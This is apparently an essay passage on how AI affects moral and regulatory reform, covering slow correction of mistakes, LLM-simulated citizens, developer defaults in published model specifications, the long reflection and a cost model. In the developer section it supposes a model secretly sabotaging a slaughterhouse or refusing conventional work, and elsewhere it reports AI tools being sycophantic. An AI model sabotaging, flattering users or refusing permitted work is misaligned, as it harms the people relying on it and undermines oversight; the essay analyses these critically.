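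American law may be part of the reason, because it imposes something like Chesterton's duty to inquire. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against the Reagan administration for scrapping a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in cars without adequately explaining why. An official who deletes a rule on a model's recommendation may be unable to explain the decision well enough to satisfy a court. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports growing concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. But courts protect a rule only if somebody sues, and the people who benefit from an obscure rule may not know it exists.

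### Why correction may stay slow

Officials can now write rules faster too. According to Undark (2026), the US Department of Transportation has planned to use Google's Gemini to draft a complete regulation from an idea in 30 days. No comparable tool speeds up finding out whether a regulation was a good idea.

Before a society ends a mistaken reform, the harm has to appear, people have to notice it and agree on its cause, and a legislature has to act. AI can shorten the second step, as the search for racial covenants in Santa Clara County suggests, but it can do little to speed up the first. In the middle of the twentieth century, many American states sealed adoption records, partly to protect adopted children from the stigma of illegitimacy. The children were best placed to say whether this was a mistake, but they had to grow up before they could ask where they came from. Their views as adults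 did not yet exist in 1950, so an AI could not have learned them then, however much it had read.

How long it takes to repeal a mistaken reform depends on politics. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Full-Stack Alignment* that democratic feedback and regulation take years or decades, while technology changes quickly. Suppose the harm from a mistaken ban takes four years to appear, people take three more to recognize it, and the legislature takes another three to repeal the ban. If AI cuts the time to recognize the harm to six months, the ban still lasts seven and a half years instead of ten.

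Norms are even harder to monitor, because people's standards change along with their circumstances. Ranisch and Salloch (2026) point out in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* that most research on how technology changes morality examines past changes, such as the contraceptive pill's effect on sexual morality. By the time researchers can study such a change, they and the people they interview have grown up with it.

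### Testing reforms on simulated people

If real harms take years to appear, a society might first look for them in a simulation, with language models playing the part of citizens. Some results of such simulations are impressive. Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and had a model use each transcript to answer a standard social survey as that person would. The model matched people's answers about 85 percent as well as the people matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 simulate 70 American survey experiments. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, and the correlation was no lower for unpublished experiments, which could not have been in the model's training data.

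With a correlation of 0.85, the model mostly ranked the effects in the right order, but it tended to exaggerate their size. These experiments also measured people's answers shortly after they read something, whereas a moral reform depends on what people do over many years. In the study of AI persuasion, a simulator that perfectly predicted the 12.9-point change in attitudes right after the conversation would have overstated the change that remained months later by a factor of almost seven.

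Simulated citizens may also share the faults of the model that simulates them. Qiu and colleagues ran a version of their feedback loop in which one small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played both 100 people and a trusted authority. Opinions converged near one extreme on all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations. The data from real users were much more mixed. Some of the convergence may come from using one model for everyone, so a legislature that tested a reform on such a population could mistake the model's tendencies for evidence about people.

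Simulation is more useful for exposing flaws in a plan than for predicting its results. Oregon, for example, stopped arresting drug users long before most of its new treatment money arrived. Anyone who had worked through the timetable, with or without AI, could have asked what would happen in between. Finding such questions through simulation can improve a trial reform or stop a bad one early. It would be unwise to replace a trial with a good simulated result, at least until forecasters have published predictions before real reforms begin and other people have checked them a decade later.

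### What developers tell their models

Companies that build chatbots have to decide how far a model may depart from accepted morality. In the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026, Anthropic allows Claude to reach novel and controversial conclusions when it inquires into ethics, but wants it to keep a very strong default toward acting in conventional, expected ways. Under the constitution, Claude should treat a conclusion that conflicts seriously with values most people share as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong, however convincing that reasoning seems.

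OpenAI's Model Spec, as of the end of 2025, puts more weight on what a model says. It asks a model to describe the significant views fairly when a question is contested, and never to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. Anthropic also asks for balance on contested political questions, but its default mainly prevents a model from acting on a mistaken moral conclusion, while OpenAI's rule mainly prevents a model from talking people into one.

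The case for such defaults rests on scale. A person who acts on the belief that property is theft can rob a few houses before the police stop them. Copies of a model that reached the same conclusion could act on it in millions of places on the same day. A clever argument for a terrible act is also far more likely to contain a hidden mistake than to be a moral discovery, whether a person or a model makes it. The defaults still let moral discoveries have an effect, because a model can present its argument to people, who can decide whether to act on it.

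The objection is that this builds status quo bias into a system that more and more people rely on. A chatbot built to the same specification in 1800 might have discussed abolition with anyone who raised it and still helped a slave catcher write his notices, because that was conventional conduct. OpenAI's approach has a related weakness, because it treats a view as significant partly because enough people hold it, and in 1700 hardly anyone in Europe publicly held that slavery should end everywhere. In the experiments on moral dilemmas, many models already favored inaction without being told to.

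Using the reversal test, a critic can ask developers whether models should be even more conventional than they are, and if not, why the present setting should be about right. Developers can reasonably answer that nobody can yet verify a model's moral judgment, and that they intend to loosen the restrictions as methods for checking it improve. Anthropic, for example, says it expects to give Claude more autonomy as trust grows. This answer defends the default as a temporary measure. Because rules often last through inattention, a developer should treat such a default like a trial reform, setting a date to review it and saying what evidence would change it.

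Developers could permit AI models more unconventional refusals than unconventional actions, because a model that openly declines to act leaves the decision with people. If a model refuses to help slaughter pigs, a practice most people approve of, the owner can usually find someone else, so little is lost if the model is wrong. Secretly sabotaging the slaughterhouse would do real damage if the model were wrong, and people could no longer rely on the model.

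### A long reflection

Some philosophers want a much longer pause before the largest decisions. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), discuss a "long reflection". Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then spend a long time, perhaps centuries, working out what is worth pursuing before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems. AI makes the idea more pressing, because whoever controls very capable systems might be able to impose one set of values permanently.

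In the cost model, the proposal suits choices where a mistake would be permanent and waiting does little harm compared with what is at stake. Suppose an irreversible choice has a 90 percent chance of being right and would do a million units of harm if wrong. The expected harm of choosing now is 100,000 units, while waiting a century at 100 units of harm a year does at most 10,000. Waiting is worthwhile if the century is likely to reveal whether the choice is wrong.

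In a 2021 blog post, Hanson called the long reflection a crazy bad idea. He argues that irreversible change is ordinary, because many small choices about where to live, what to build and whom to marry add up within a few decades to changes that nobody could practically undo. Preventing such changes for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that merely prevented nuclear war. People would also get used to a static world of debate and might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a broad consensus, a small group could keep it going forever, causing the kind of lock-in it was meant to prevent.

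This is a strong objection to stopping all irreversible change, but a weaker one to postponing a short list of choices that few actors can make, such as launching self-replicating probes or giving an AI permanent power to enforce a legal code. Governments could in principle watch for those choices without policing marriages. MacAskill treats the long reflection as an ideal that people may only be able to approximate, and suggests aiming for a "morally exploratory world" where different societies keep trying different ways of life.

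Even a narrow pause harms people who are suffering under existing wrongs, and a society could easily justify delay by calling it "reflection." The argument for waiting applies to choices that would close off later ones, and freeing people from a wrong usually does not do that.

### The cost model with AI

The boxing example can show how these effects combine. The existing practice still does 10 units of harm a year if it is wrong, and the ban still does 10 units a year if it is mistaken.

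| What AI changes | Years of waiting (w) | Years until a mistaken reform ends (r) | Permanent harm of a mistake (K) | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Study is faster | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Mistakes end sooner | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Both | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Study is faster, but only the noticing of mistakes speeds up | 1 | 7.5 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Both, but mistakes are shared and leave permanent harm | 1 | 2 | 100 | 0.92 |

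If AI only speeds up study, the confidence needed to justify acting rises. If it speeds up correction equally, the threshold returns to 0.67. If it only ended mistakes sooner, it would be reasonable to act on much less confidence.

The fifth row is probably closer to the truth for most moral reforms, because AI speeds up reading and analysis more than it speeds up harm or politics. The case for waiting is stronger there than in the first row, but only for a year. A country that used AI as an excuse to wait five years would lose the benefit and go on doing 10 units of harm a year if the practice was wrong.

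The second row assumes that a year of study settles the question. If a reform's harms take twenty years to appear, a year of AI-assisted study cannot reveal them, and the country has only stopped looking sooner. For such reforms, a small trial that begins now may provide more evidence than any amount of faster analysis.

Shared errors raise K in the last row, because when everyone makes the same mistake at once, nobody is left to copy the old practice from. The case for caution depends on AI making mistaken reforms harder to undo than old wrongs. If chatbots also entrenched support for the existing rule, so that a missed chance for reform did 100 units of permanent harm (L) too, the threshold would fall from 0.92 to 0.52.

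AI can also distort estimates of p. Suppose a model says that it is 95 percent sure a reform is right, but its judgments at that level of confidence are right only 70 percent of the time. In the last row, if a country trusted the model, it would reform at once, at an expected cost of 36, whereas waiting a year would have an expected cost of 7. The error may also favour what the user already wants. A source familiar with the HUD records told FedScoop that AI tools are sycophantic and tend to adopt the user's preferred outcome. A minister who favours a ban and an opponent of the ban could consult the same model and both become more certain.

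Researchers can check a model's confidence in its factual forecasts by counting how many of the past predictions to which it gave a 95 percent chance came true, but they cannot check its confidence in moral verdicts this way.
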